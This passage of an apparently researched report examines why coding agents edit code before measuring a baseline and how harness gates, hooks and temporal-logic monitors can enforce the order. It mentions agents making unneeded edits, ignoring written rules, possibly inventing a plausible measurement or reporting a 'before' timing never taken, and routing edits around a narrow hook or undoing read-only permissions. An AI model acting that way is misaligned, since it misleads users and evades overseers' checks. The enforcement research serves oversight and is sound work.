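The request "Fix this bug" implies that the bug exists, and an agent that accepts this has little reason to check. Gloaguen and colleagues compare this behavior to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user believes.

The prompt experiment is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations because it changed the prompt's wording while keeping the models and tasks the same. Explicitly telling the models that they could change nothing greatly reduced unneeded edits, while increasing reasoning effort barely helped.

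But agents don't always believe the bug report. Sonnet 4.6 usually left a faulty fix unchanged, even though the user had correctly reported that something was broken. It may have taken the earlier patch as proof that someone had already fixed the problem. A tendency to trust the most visible evidence would explain both mistakes better than a tendency to believe the user.

### Answering questions with edits

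*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about how existing software works. If agents edit only because users ask for fixes, they should not propose edits in response to such questions. The paper calls it "edit bias" when an agent proposes code changes before understanding the project.

RepoProbe contains 500 questions about 50 popular projects in 15 programming languages, taken from GitHub Discussions, where developers ask each other for help. Each question has an answer that developers accepted. Twenty models answered the questions in the Claude Code harness, where they could search and read the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each response up to nine points for covering a checklist of facts from the accepted answer, with a tenth point for clarity.

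GPT-5.2 had the best average score, 62.7%, and answered 26.0% of the questions perfectly. Yang and colleagues then took the answers from three models that had scored below 60% and sorted those answers by what had gone wrong.

| Main fault | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini 3 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the code but misread it | 29.2% | 43.0% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| Gave a shallow explanation | 38.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% | 28.2% |
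| Missed relevant files | 17.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 18.9% |
| Edit bias | 10.4% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Referred to things that don't exist | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

Edit bias accounts for about one in six low-scoring answers, and for a smaller share of all answers. Misreading the code was twice as common. Gemini 3 Flash assigned the categories, and the researchers manually checked the answers it labelled as edit bias. That check would catch false positives but not cases of edit bias that Gemini put in another category.

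The main example also fits the task-framing explanation. A user asked whether it was possible to add a setting for where a program saves its logs. The program was crashing on Windows because it lacked permission to create a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut to a file. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting, which would not have stopped the crash. The maintainer's answer was to copy the file instead of linking to it.

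Both answers propose an edit. GPT-5.2 mistakenly accepted the user's idea of the solution without looking for the cause, much as an agent in FixedBench accepts that a bug exists. A better test of an editing habit would use only questions that don't suggest a change and whose correct answer doesn't involve one.

FixedBench offers a different hint of such a habit. When Sonnet 4.6 received only the bug report, it added a test in 69.2% of the runs where it left the working code alone and in 41.4% of the runs where it edited that code. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that writing a test gives the agent a harmless way to act. Agents that test more may equally be better at noticing that the bug is gone.

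### Instructions lost in long runs

A model can lose track of an instruction as a run gets longer or when the harness condenses the conversation, which may be why the research agents ignored some of their rules.

This explains a skipped final check better than a skipped baseline, because the baseline is due at the start, when the instruction is still recent. FixedBench's added instructions were only a few lines long, and agents still edited code after seeing that the bug was gone. The agents in Cao and colleagues' study had the company's policies in their context, and the longest conversations in the retail tasks, those of Mistral-Large-3, averaged only 27.6 turns.

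A lost instruction is a more plausible reason for skipping a measurement when an agent makes many changes in one session. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for a timing before every edit and then requests twenty improvements over an afternoon. By the last request, the instruction may be hundreds of steps back or missing from the harness's summary. This is a likely cause if the agent times the page before the first few edits and then stops, but probably not if it never times the page at all.

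### Slow tests and broken environments

Some test suites take an hour to run, or need a database and a dozen packages before any test will start. An agent with a limited number of steps may skip the baseline to save steps for the repair.

FixedBench offers some support for this, since agents given only the bug report tried to reproduce the bug less often in the harder setup. When agents had explicit permission to change nothing, the harder setup made almost no difference. In the runs where Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone, it had first tried to reproduce the bug 81.4% of the time in the easy setup and 82.8% in the harder one. The agent could do the extra work but tended not to when the instructions left it optional.

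Mohsin and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks. Before they trained it, Qwen3-Coder-30B reproduced the bug first in 94.4% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 7.1% on SWE-bench Pro. It ran tests at all in only 31.1% of its Pro runs, so difficult environments may partly explain the lower rate there.

But the reproduction rate was also only 15.7% on SWE-bench Lite, where the agent ran tests in 96.3% of its runs. Lite and Verified are both subsets of the original SWE-bench and draw on the same projects, so the effort of testing can't easily explain a gap of nearly 80 points between them. The setup or the method of recognising reproductions may have differed between the two benchmarks. Until someone explains that gap, the low rate on Pro is weak evidence that agents skip reproduction because of the effort involved.

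Slow tests are also a problem for developers who train agents. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls test execution an important bottleneck in training and describes reward models that score an agent's work without running the hidden tests. These models save developers time, but they don't make a baseline faster to run for an agent working on a real project.

### When skipping is a reasonable choice

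A strong model may find the bug by reading the code, in which case reproducing it adds little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using a simple harness that left most decisions about testing to the models.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
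|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 tasks but solved nearly as many tasks as the leader. It may have measured in other ways, because the study counted only new Python files with test-like names and missed one-line commands and runs of the project's own tests.

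The researchers also gave four of the models prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing test files. The models started or stopped writing them as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, but the number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A large benefit from simply writing more test files therefore looks unlikely for these models. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of two percentage points, as in the incentive model, because that would be only 10 tasks.

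Agents may act before they measure partly because they write poor tests. *REAgent* (2026) counts a model's tests as correct if they reproduce the original bug, pass after the developers' fix, and don't wrongly report that existing behaviour has broken. On average, only 12.97% of the tests models wrote without extra guidance met that standard. REAgent's method raised the figure to between 23.44% and 46.41%. *REAgent* also found that even imperfect tests helped agents repair more code.

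Comparing the old and new code can still help a weaker model. In another experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, the harness ran each of Qwen3-Coder-30B's reproductions with and without the patch. If the reproduction passed both times, the harness rejected the patch and stopped searching that part of the code. This system solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.4% without the comparison step. The harness always acted on the result, whereas agents that write extra tests can ignore them.

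Agents seem to skip checks mostly out of habit rather than by judging each task. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents keep the same habits on small and large patches, whereas agents that judged each task would check more when they had reason for doubt. A fixed habit of skipping can still be reasonable on average when stale reports, which need no change, are very rare and tests take a lot of time or compute. In the incentive model, skipping is the better choice if fewer than about 1% of reports are stale.

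### Telling the causes apart

Training could also explain several of the other causes. A model trained only on tasks with real bugs may learn to trust bug reports and to respond with edits. So even if a different prompt changes the behaviour, training could still be the original cause.

| Explanation | What should make agents measure first more often |
|---|---|
| Training | Retraining on some tasks that need no change, with a penalty for unneeded edits |
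| Task framing | Asking whether the bug still exists before asking for a fix |
| Editing habit | Retraining or a gate, since neutral wording should help little |
| Lost instructions | Repeating the instruction just before each change |
| Cost | Faster tests and a working environment |
| Sound judgement | Signs that the report may be out of date or the bug is hard to see |

To test the training explanation, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same number of tasks and limits on run length. The first copy would get only tasks that need a change. For the second, 20% of the tasks would already be fixed, and it would get the reward on those only if it left the code alone. Both copies would then work on new bug reports with a neutral prompt. If training on tasks that always need a change is the cause, the second copy should more often reproduce the bug before editing. The researchers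 would have to hide the version history, or the second copy might learn to check the latest commit instead of running anything.

A second experiment could separate three of the other explanations without any training. It would tell one agent to reproduce each bug before editing and vary three conditions:

- The request either says "fix this bug" or asks whether the bug is still there and, if so, to fix it.
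- The instruction to reproduce comes either just before the request or before a long stretch of unrelated work.
- The tests take either two seconds or ten minutes.

These conditions make eight combinations. With 100 runs of each, every comparison would have 400 runs on each side. That would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the agent reproduces first. If framing matters, the neutral question should help even when the tests are fast and the instruction is recent. If memory matters, the agent should skip this step more often after the unrelated work. If waiting time matters, it should skip more often when the tests are slow.

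Half the reports in each combination should describe bugs that no longer exist. Researchers could then record separately whether the agent tried to reproduce the bug before its first edit and whether it left the code alone when the bug didn't appear. They need both records because an agent can check more often without making fewer unneeded edits, as Sonnet 4.6 did in FixedBench.

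## Do written instructions make agents take the first step?

Telling an agent to reproduce the bug or run the tests before editing usually makes it do so more often. Some models still skip the step, and the instruction rarely changes how many tasks agents solve. It takes almost no effort to write, though, so it is the obvious remedy to try first.

### What the instructions look like

Users can put an instruction in the prompt for a single task, and a harness's developers can put one in the system prompt for every task. Instructions for a project can go in AGENTS.md or a similar file, which many harnesses load at the start of a session. Some coding tools also have a planning mode, in which the agent investigates and proposes a plan before editing anything.

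SWE-agent's instructions list five steps in about 350 characters, from reading the code to considering edge cases. The agent is supposed to run a script that reproduces the error before it edits the code, but the steps don't cover what to do if the script runs without an error.

For the shop's slow page, a more complete instruction might be:

> Before editing any file, run time_page.sh ten times and save all the timings in baseline.txt. If the average is below 1 second, stop and report that the page is not slow. Otherwise, find out which part takes longest, fix it, and run the script ten more times.

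This instruction specifies the command, when to run it, and what the agent should do with either result. Permission to stop matters because asking only for a reproduction may not reduce unneeded edits, as FixedBench showed.

### A short prompt and a long one

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs in which the OpenHands and SWE-agent harnesses used the same model. OpenHands has a much longer system prompt than SWE-agent, at 5,602 characters in eight sections. The prompt puts testing before implementation and adds advice on searching, code quality and debugging.

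| Model | Solved with SWE-agent | Solved with OpenHands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 70.4% | 3.8 points |

Claude 4 Sonnet did only slightly more checking with OpenHands's longer prompt than with SWE-agent's short one, averaging 20.0 validation actions per run compared with 18.2. It wrote more reproduction scripts in SWE-agent, whose prompt specifically asks for one, and searched more in OpenHands. The prompts seem to have affected the kind of work the agent did more than the amount.

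Mehtiyev and Assunção may be right that stronger models depend less on prompts, but the 19-point gap can't be attributed to the longer prompt alone. The harnesses also have different tools, including different ways to edit a file, and a weaker model may benefit more from better tools. The comparison also can't show what an instruction to test first achieves, because the validation counts combine checks before and after the edit, and neither harness ran without instructions.

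### Changing one step of the plan

A better test keeps the harness and the model fixed and changes only the instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) did this with SWE-agent and four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. All four are far behind the strongest models of December 2026. The standard plan was to read the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers collected 21,120 runs with this plan and seven variations.

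Even with the standard plan, every model except Devstral-small tended to skip reproduction. GPT-5 mini often skipped it on easier tasks and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

| Change to the plan | Effect on the agents' steps | Effect on tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No plan at all | Devstral-small mostly kept the standard order; the DeepSeek models mostly read and then edited | Fewer for all four models |
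| Reproduction left out | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan | Fewer for all four |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | GPT-5 mini ran them first; Devstral-small ran them after reading the code | Slightly fewer for these two, with a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to editing; Devstral-small still reproduced first | Almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V3; moderately fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
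| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely | More for all four |

The third variation comes closest to an instruction to take a baseline. GPT-5 mini consistently ran the existing tests first when told to, even though it usually skipped writing a reproduction, possibly because running existing tests is less work than writing one that triggers a bug. The same instruction seems to have distracted DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues suggest that long test output early in the run led it to start fixing the test environment instead of finding the bug.

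DeepSeek-R1's results provide little evidence about any of these steps. When the researchers removed reproduction from its plan, it produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 runs, and many of those runs ended early.

The study's overall compliance score is also a poor measure of skipped first steps. It is the cube root of three fractions multiplied together: the share of planned steps that the agent took, the share in the right order, and the share of its kinds of action that belonged to the plan. An agent that skips reproduction but does the other three steps in order scores

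(0.75 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.83.

An agent that does all four steps in order but also takes two kinds of action outside the plan scores

(1 × 1 × 4/6)^(1/3) ≈ 0.87.

The second agent gets little credit for reproducing the bug. Running the project's own tests counts as an action outside the standard plan, so an agent can even lose points for taking a baseline.

Even with the plan repeated every five steps, GPT-5 mini took only 71% of the planned steps on tasks it solved and 75% on tasks it failed. An agent that always skipped reproduction but took every other step would score 75%. Forgetting the plan therefore can't explain most of the steps GPT-5 mini skipped, although the reminders may have helped in other ways.

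Reproducing the problem first can also backfire. Without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 tasks that it had failed with one. Much of this was chance. When the researchers counted only tasks with consistent results across repeated runs, 4 to 16 per model remained. In those cases, the agent following the plan had written an incorrect reproduction test and then kept patching the code to satisfy it.

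### Asking for more tests

In the prompt experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues instructed two models to write at least one test file per task because these models had written few or a moderate number of them. They instructed two other models, which had written many, not to write any new test files or scripts.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Tasks solved, before and after | Text the model processed |
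|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test | 322 of 500 | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test | 185 of 500 | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 342 of 500 | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 376 of 500 | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

The instructions affected how much text the agents processed much more than how often they succeeded. Kimi K2 Thinking processed about half as much text when it wrote fewer tests. The change for Gemini 3 Pro was small enough to be due to chance.

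GPT-5.2's totals were identical because it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. With 54 tasks changing, the standard error of the net change is about 7.3 tasks (√54), so the data are consistent with an effect of up to about 3 percentage points either way. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the range is from a loss of about 6.5 points to a gain of 1.3, so discouraging tests may have done some harm.

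The result isn't evidence against taking baselines, because the instruction to write a test file didn't say when to run the new test. An agent could comply by writing its test after the patch and never running it on the old code. In the original runs that included a test file, agents created the first one about 40% of the way through on average, but the study doesn't compare that point with the first edit. Agents told not to write test files could still take a baseline by running the project's own tests.

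Most of these tests also checked little by themselves. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests with an average of 25 statements that printed a value and about 5 that checked one. A printed value, such as 0.8, is hard to interpret without knowing what the old code printed.

### Test-first prompts

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested the effect of adding instructions to write tests before implementing the fix. The experiment used a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model solved 31 tasks both with and without the instructions, but its patches broke 9.94% of previously passing tests with them and 6.08% without.

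Alonso and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that long instructions crowd out useful information in a small model's context. A simpler explanation is that a few patches dominate the totals. In their data, four patches caused 683 of the 799 broken tests with the test-first prompt. About 25 patches broke at least one test with the prompt, compared with 26 without it. The agent produced 75 patches with the prompt and 86 without it, so the share that broke something rose slightly, from 30% to 33%. These results don't show that testing first prevents damage, and they are only weak evidence that it causes any.

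Adding a list of the tests that covered each source file reduced the share of broken tests to 1.82%, and the agent solved 29 tasks. About as many patches still broke something, but they broke far fewer tests. An instruction to "run the tests" may therefore be more useful if it names the relevant tests, since an agent in a large project may not know which ones they are.

Test-first work has had better results on new web applications. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), which used 20 applications, every test-driven setup with the model MiniMax M3 scored higher than the same agent without one. Qwen3.5 did not improve consistently. The software around the model organised the testing, so the experiment covers more than a written instruction. New applications also have no earlier behaviour to measure as a baseline.

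### Instruction files in a project

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without an instruction file, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on 138 tasks from projects that had them, which could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it by 2 points on those tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench tasks, which could also be chance. They raised costs by 20% or more.

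The agents did follow much of what was in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. All the models also ran more tests when a file was present, but Gloaguen and colleagues didn't report whether the extra tests came before the first edit. Using a named tool is also easier than following an instruction about order, because the agent only has to pick one command over another, whereas taking a baseline first means delaying an edit it may already have worked out.

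Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 6,541 commits by agents in 268 real-world repositories against the instructions in force at the time. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. The method can't show whether agents followed a rule such as "run the tests before you edit", because a commit doesn't record the order in which the work was done.

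Voria and colleagues also cite a survey by Ardic and colleagues in which the instruction files of 249 out of 300 projects included commands for running tests. Advice on testing strategy was much less common. A typical agent has probably been given the commands for running tests but no instruction about when to run them.

An instruction file can even discourage a baseline. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a project whose file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. The agent ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. The difference comes from a handful of tasks and could be chance, but one would expect such a warning to have this effect. Developers who include one should also name a faster set of tests to run before editing. Across 17 tasks in three projects, Khatri found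 no clear effect of the files on how often Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 succeeded, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

Agents can also follow a rules file too closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports runs from October 2026 in which a rules file conflicted with the assigned tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it obeyed the file, while three other agents followed the task. A baseline rule could cause a similar conflict if it applied to every request, including urgent repairs and comment corrections, so it should list its exceptions.

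### Planning before editing

A planning mode has the agent investigate before it edits, but the agent can still finish a sensible plan for the slow page without ever loading it. If the mode allows only reading, the agent may not be able to run the timing script until the user has approved the plan, so measuring the baseline has to be the plan's first step.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that users should check whether an agent's plan includes reproducing the bug. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted this step than with no plan. A plan that goes straight from reading to editing could therefore make an agent less likely to run a baseline. However, the researchers supplied the plans, and an agent may treat its own plan differently.

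### How reliable is an instruction?

Even with the most successful prompt that Gloaguen and colleagues tested in FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 did not try to reproduce the bug before editing in nearly one run in five. If that rate held for a team with 200 bug reports a week, the agent would skip this step on about 37 of them, and someone would have to check the trajectories to find out which.

A team can measure how well its own instruction works by running the agent on a sample of tasks and checking the order of its actions. A perfect result on a small sample proves less than it seems to. If the agent takes the baseline in all 50 of 50 independent runs, the true rate of skipping could still be as high as

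1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a single skip. The team would also have to repeat the test after changing models, since Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini responded differently to the same plan.

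## How can software block a change until the first step is done?

The harness carries out every action an agent requests, so it can act as a gate and refuse an edit until a baseline exists. It can also measure the baseline itself before the agent starts. Both methods require someone to have written the right rule, but they don't rely on the model to follow an instruction, which even the best prompts could not ensure. In recent trials, mostly of simulated customer service, gates stopped the out-of-order actions they could recognise. Their effect on task success ranged from a small loss to a large gain.

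### Measuring before the agent starts

The simplest method is for the harness, not the agent, to measure the baseline. Before the shop's harness sends the model anything, it runs time_page.sh ten times, saves a baseline record like the one described earlier, and puts the result in the agent's first message.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this arrangement for a related job, deciding whether a new version of an agent is ready for release. Controlling software, not the agent, runs a fixed command and checks a fixed exit condition. It runs the current version on the test cases first and uses the results, including how much they vary between runs, as the baseline for the new version. The guide suggests starting with five to ten tasks whose results can be checked without anyone's judgement.

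A harness can only do this if someone has already chosen the command. That is realistic for a test suite or a page known to be slow, but a new bug report usually comes without a test. The agent then has to write code that reproduces the bug, and the harness can only require it to do so before editing the program.

The harness can keep the source files read-only until it has recorded a baseline, and give the agent a separate writable folder for its reproduction script. The agent must not be able to lift this restriction, since an agent with full control of the machine could change the file permissions back. Some programs write temporary files next to their source code when they run, so the harness may need to measure the baseline in a writable copy.

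Another way is a hook, a piece of code that inspects each tool call before it runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested hooks on simulated airline bookings, and one of its rules required a read before a write. If any rule rejects a call, the booking function doesn't run, so the database stays unchanged. The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment without hooks. Refused calls could have taken effect there, so the software deleted them from the record before the replay. A team that counts skipped baselines from trajectories also needs to separate refused edits from those that ran.

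A hook also has to detect edits however the agent makes them. An agent can change a file with the editing tool, a shell command, a code formatter or a script it has just written. A hook that checks only the editing tool misses the other methods, while making the files read-only blocks all of them.

### Writing the sequence as a program

The shop could also take the order of steps away from the model altogether. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that ordinary code should decide what happens next and should call the model only for work that needs judgement. For the slow page, such a program might look like this:

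```
before = time_page(runs=10)
if before.average < 1.0:
    stop("The page is not slow.")
cause = ask_model("Which part takes longest?", profile_page())
ask_model_to_fix(cause)
after = time_page(runs=10)
report(before, after)
```

The model can use any tool while it fixes the cause, but the program doesn't reach that line until it has timed the page. The program also checks the result and stops if the page loads in 0.8 seconds, even if the model would have gone on to make a change.

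Qi and colleagues illustrate their argument with a job that fetches eight web pages and summarises each one. A three-line loop visits all eight, whereas a model that picks each next step might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or stop early. They apply the same reasoning to a check that has to come before a write.

They report that their agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps, and the best of the other agents they list scored 80.4%. The agents probably differ in tools and prompts as well as in what controls the order of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed sequence, and it doesn't involve baselines.

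Qi and colleagues accept that a model-led agent may be better suited to open-ended exploration. Software repair is only partly open-ended, because measuring, making the change and measuring again have a fixed order, but the search for the cause between the first measurement and the change does not. The program can run that search as a loop with a maximum number of steps and let the model choose each step.

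How the program handles a failed step matters as much as the order of the steps. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes software that carries out a plan written in everyday language, one step at a time, and checks the output of each. If a step fails too many times, the software uses a plain answer from the model instead so that the plan can finish. That would be a bad way to handle a baseline, because if the timing script kept crashing, the model might supply a plausible number and the rest of the plan would rely on it.

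### A rule with two states

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. The rule that no edit may happen until a baseline exists is

(¬edit) W baseline.

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W stands for "weak until". The formula forbids edits until a baseline occurs, or for the whole run if one never does. *MENTOR* uses a rule of the same form to forbid travel bookings until the agent has checked the distance.

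The word "weak" is important here. The ordinary "until", written U, would also require a baseline to happen eventually, so an agent that read a bug report, saw that it was a duplicate and stopped would break the rule. With W, doing nothing is always allowed. The same rule can look backwards:

G(edit → O baseline).

G means "at every step" and O means "now or at some earlier step", so the formula means that whenever there is an edit, there has already been a baseline.

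To enforce the rule, the harness needs a monitor with only two states, locked and unlocked.

| State | Agent asks to read | Agent asks to edit | Harness records a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Allow | Refuse | Switch to unlocked |
| Unlocked | Allow | Allow | Stay unlocked |

Suppose the shop's rule asks for a baseline of test results. A short run might go like this:

| Request | State before | What the harness does | State after |
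|---|---|---|---|
| Read the page's source file | Locked | Returns the code | Locked |
| Rewrite the database query | Locked | Refuses, and names the test command to run first | Locked |
| Run the tests | Locked | Runs them and saves each result by name | Unlocked |
| Rewrite the database query | Unlocked | Makes the edit | Unlocked |

The refused edit never happened, so the actions that took place were a read, a test run and an edit, which satisfies the formula. However long the run gets, the monitor only has to store whether the first step is done. It stores this outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it.

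The harness has to check an edit before applying it, but it can check a baseline only after the run, when there is a result. If the tests crash on startup, the agent still has no baseline, so the monitor should keep blocking edits.

The rule also has to specify what the baseline must measure. In *MENTOR*'s travel example, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal, because the software tracks each route separately. Similarly, timing the order-history page shouldn't unlock edits to the checkout page.

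Formulas like these can also grade finished runs. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks recorded runs against temporal rules without a model as the judge. One of its checks requires everything named in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool's output. A similar check on numbers would catch an agent that reported a "before" timing it had never taken.

### Baselines that expire

A baseline describes the files as they were when the harness measured them. If a colleague then changes the page, the old timing no longer describes the code that the agent is about to edit. The shop can add a second rule:

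G(outside change → ((¬edit) W baseline)).

After any outside change, the ban on editing starts again and lasts until there is a new baseline. In the monitor, this adds one transition from unlocked back to locked. An outside change isn't a tool call, so it won't trigger a hook. The harness can instead save a fingerprint of the files after each of the agent's own actions and compare it with the files just before the next edit.

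*SWE-Touch* shows why this is worth doing. It found that users made changes in 59% of the recorded coding sessions it analyzed. In its main experiment, nine models worked on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks while a simulated user edited the same code, making small, plausible changes that conflicted with the repair. The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5's rate fell by 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B's by 16.5. In 63.3% of the runs where a model failed a task it had solved without interference, the user's conflicting change was still in the code at the end.

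Telling the agent about the change didn't reliably help. When the simulated user edited the code silently, all four models in that part of the experiment did worse. When the user also sent a message about the edit, one model did slightly better than with the silent edit and three did slightly worse. A lock doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything.

Still, nobody has shown that expiring baselines would recover those 7.7 points. The tests for the bug are designed to fail both before and after the conflicting change, so a repeated baseline could look just like the old one. The refusal message should therefore list the lines that changed. Running more tests may not be enough either. In a sample of runs where the agent removed or replaced the user's change, it ran a median of one test afterwards in both the successful and the failed runs.

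Expiring the baseline can also waste time. When the simulated user's changes didn't conflict with the task, average success across seven models shifted by only 0.1 points, so most harmless edits would trigger an unnecessary new baseline. If the tests take twenty minutes, the shop may want the baseline to expire only when someone changes a file that the page uses.

If a colleague changes the code while the agent is partway through its work, the files will contain both the colleague's change and part of the agent's. Timing the code in that state doesn't give a valid baseline. The harness can instead make a separate copy of the original code, apply only the colleague's change, and time that copy.

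### Checking each call with a solver

A two-state monitor is enough for one rule. A company with dozens of rules, some of which depend on who the customer is, needs something more general. In December 2025, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, presented Agent-C, in which developers write the rules in a small language of their own. The shop's rule would be roughly:

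```
Before(edit(page = p), True, time_page(page = q), p == q)
```

Under this rule, the agent must time a page at least once before editing it. A rule can also depend on the output of the earlier call. For example, one rule for a simulated shop requires that the agent look up the customer first, that the lookup succeed, and that the order belong to that customer.

Agent-C handles each tool call in four steps:

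1. The model proposes a call.
2. The software looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks whether the run could still satisfy the rules with this call added.
4. If it could, the call goes ahead. If not, the software discards the call and gets another from the model. After a set number of attempts, it records an error and takes no action.

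Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has followed the rules so far, it will still follow them after any call Agent-C allows. The proof covers the rules as written, which may differ from what their writers intended. It also assumes that no other process changes the data while the agent works. A coworker who saves a file partway through the run would break that assumption.

In tests on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, every model using Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of runs, as expected from the proof.

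| Tasks and model | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Succeeded without Agent-C | Succeeded with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

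A run counts as a success only if it completes the task and follows every rule, so some of the gain may come from runs that would have completed the task anyway but now do so without breaking a rule. Qwen3-32B had the most violations to remove and gained the most. Sonnet 4.5 gained less than one task out of 50 on the airline tasks, and it failed more than half of those tasks even with perfect compliance.

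The checks took time. Qwen3-32B's average task went from 333 seconds to 480, or 44% longer.

### Getting the rules from a manual

Someone still has to write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B scored the same with the translated rules as with the handwritten ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one agent.

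*MENTOR*, from October 2026, automates the translation. One model turns a manual into temporal logic formulas. A second reads the manual and invents example runs, marking each as allowed or forbidden. Ordinary software checks those marks against the formulas' results and sends any disagreements back for revision. A third model settles those the other two can't. Agreement at the end is some evidence that the formulas match the manual, but *MENTOR* doesn't claim that agreement guarantees a match.

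The software uses the finished rules to compute in advance which calls are forbidden at each point in a run and which would move the task forward. When it blocks a call, it quotes the relevant rule and names a call the agent can make instead. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required action is outstanding, but on the main benchmark it lifts this restriction after 25 calls.

*MENTOR* was tested on four sets of tasks from the MANTRA benchmark, which combines compliance and task success in a single score. Across the four sets, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five attempts rose by 14 to 27 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose by 3 to 14. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini went from 21% to 40%, while Haiku's smaller gain, from 23% to 26%, could be chance.

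A refusal seems to work better when it names the next step. DynaGuard, a rival guard in the same experiments that uses a model to judge each call, blocked 50 calls in a row in one run, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the customer's confirmation for all of them. Another guard, AgentSpec, correctly refused a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. For the shop, "Edit blocked. Run time_page.sh ten times first." is a better refusal than "Edit blocked" alone.

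Some models, such as the small and old Llama 3.1, sometimes kept repeating the blocked call. If a model's weights are downloadable, the software can also prevent it from writing a forbidden tool's name at all, which helped Llama 3.1 on all four sets.

The translation can go badly wrong when a weaker model does it. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and the agent Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of one set of tasks. When a Claude Sonnet model wrote the rules, that fell to 34%. The software also needs a model to turn written tool outputs into events that the rules can use. On another set of tasks, Qwen3 scored 80% when GPT-4.1 did this and 5% when Qwen3 did it itself. A baseline gate can mostly avoid this problem by checking a saved file of test results instead of interpreting prose.

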